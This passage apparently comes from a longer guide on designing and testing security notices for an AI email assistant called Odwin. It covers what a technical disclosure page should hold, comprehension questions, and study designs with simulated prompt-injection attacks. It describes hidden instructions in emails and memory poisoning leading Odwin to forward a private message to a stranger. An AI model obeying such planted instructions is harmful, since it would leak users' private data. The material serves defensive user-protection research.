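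Memory poisoning needs its own instruction because users can fix it themselves. The notice needs little more than a delete button and the text "Odwin saved this sentence from a link on 3 March. Did you want it to?"

### What belongs on the technical page

Chrome's warning put its technical explanation behind the "Advanced" link, and Felt and colleagues did not expect many people to read it. That was a reasonable place for details that would not change what most users did. Odwin's notices can link to a page for administrators, researchers and curious users, with:

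- the model's full name and the dates of the tests
- results for each surface, with and without safeguards, and after repeated attempts
- the range of uncertainty, which for 5 successes in 1,000 independent attempts is roughly 2 to 12 in 1,000
- how often the checks blocked legitimate work
- the CVE identifier, if there is one, and the affected versions
- when the flaw began, when the provider learned of it and when it made the repair
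- which records the provider searched, and how far back they went

The notice itself should include every step an affected user has to take. If an administrator must replace a stolen key, for example, that instruction should not appear only on this page.

### Testing the notices

Odwin's provider should test both notices before relying on them, and asking people whether they like the wording would not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) is a useful model. It tested alerts about manipulative chatbot messages on 150 people and measured separately whether they flagged a suspicious message, whether it influenced their decision, and whether they reported a broader awareness of manipulation afterwards. An alert could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

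To test the email notice, the provider could randomly assign people to three groups and have them all connect a simulated inbox to Odwin. One group would see no notice, a comparison that Li and colleagues' study lacked. Another would see only "Odwin can make mistakes, so be careful", and the third would see the full notice.

Each person would then answer a few questions with definite answers:

1. Could Odwin follow hidden instructions in an email that you have never opened? (Yes.)
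2. Which setting would stop Odwin reading messages from your bank? (Leaving their folder out.)
3. Five of 1,000 test attacks worked. Does that mean you have a 5 in 1,000 chance of an attack this year? (No.)
4. Do Odwin's checks stop every attack? (No.)

The group without a notice would show how many people can answer the first, second and fourth questions without reading it. Only people who have read the test result can fairly answer the third, so the provider could use that question to compare different wordings of the sentence that reports the result.

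Participants' behaviour matters more than their answers. The provider would record how many people excluded the bank folder and kept web pages turned off. Later in the session, Odwin would encounter a simulated attack and ask permission to forward a private message to a stranger. The provider would count how many people refused, and how many approved Odwin's requests to carry out ordinary tasks they had given it. If people in the full-notice group refused both, the notice would have frightened them without helping them tell a suspicious request from an ordinary one.

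Twenty people per task would be far too few for this test. If 30% of people limited their folders without the notice and 40% did with it, each group would need about 360 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Simulation results can still mislead. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click past warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The provider should follow up in the real product by randomly showing new users either its current notice or the new one and comparing the settings each group chooses. It should not stage attacks on people's real inboxes. A second simulated session three weeks later, with plenty of routine notifications in between, would show whether people still paid attention to the warning.

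Testing the incident notice requires a different task. The provider could give participants an invented list of 14 emails copied in a leak, including one with a password reset link and another with a bank statement. It would then check whether they chose the right password to change, whether they knew to call the bank, and how long they took. A comparison group would get a conventional breach letter about the same leak.

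The provider should decide in advance what it will do with the results. If the email notice improves people's answers but not the settings they choose, rewriting it again may achieve little. Chrome's new text added 11.5 percentage points to the share of people who understood where the threat came from, but on its own it added only 1.2 points to the share who heeded the warning. If the notice has the same problem, Odwin's provider would do better to exclude bank folders and keep web pages off by default.
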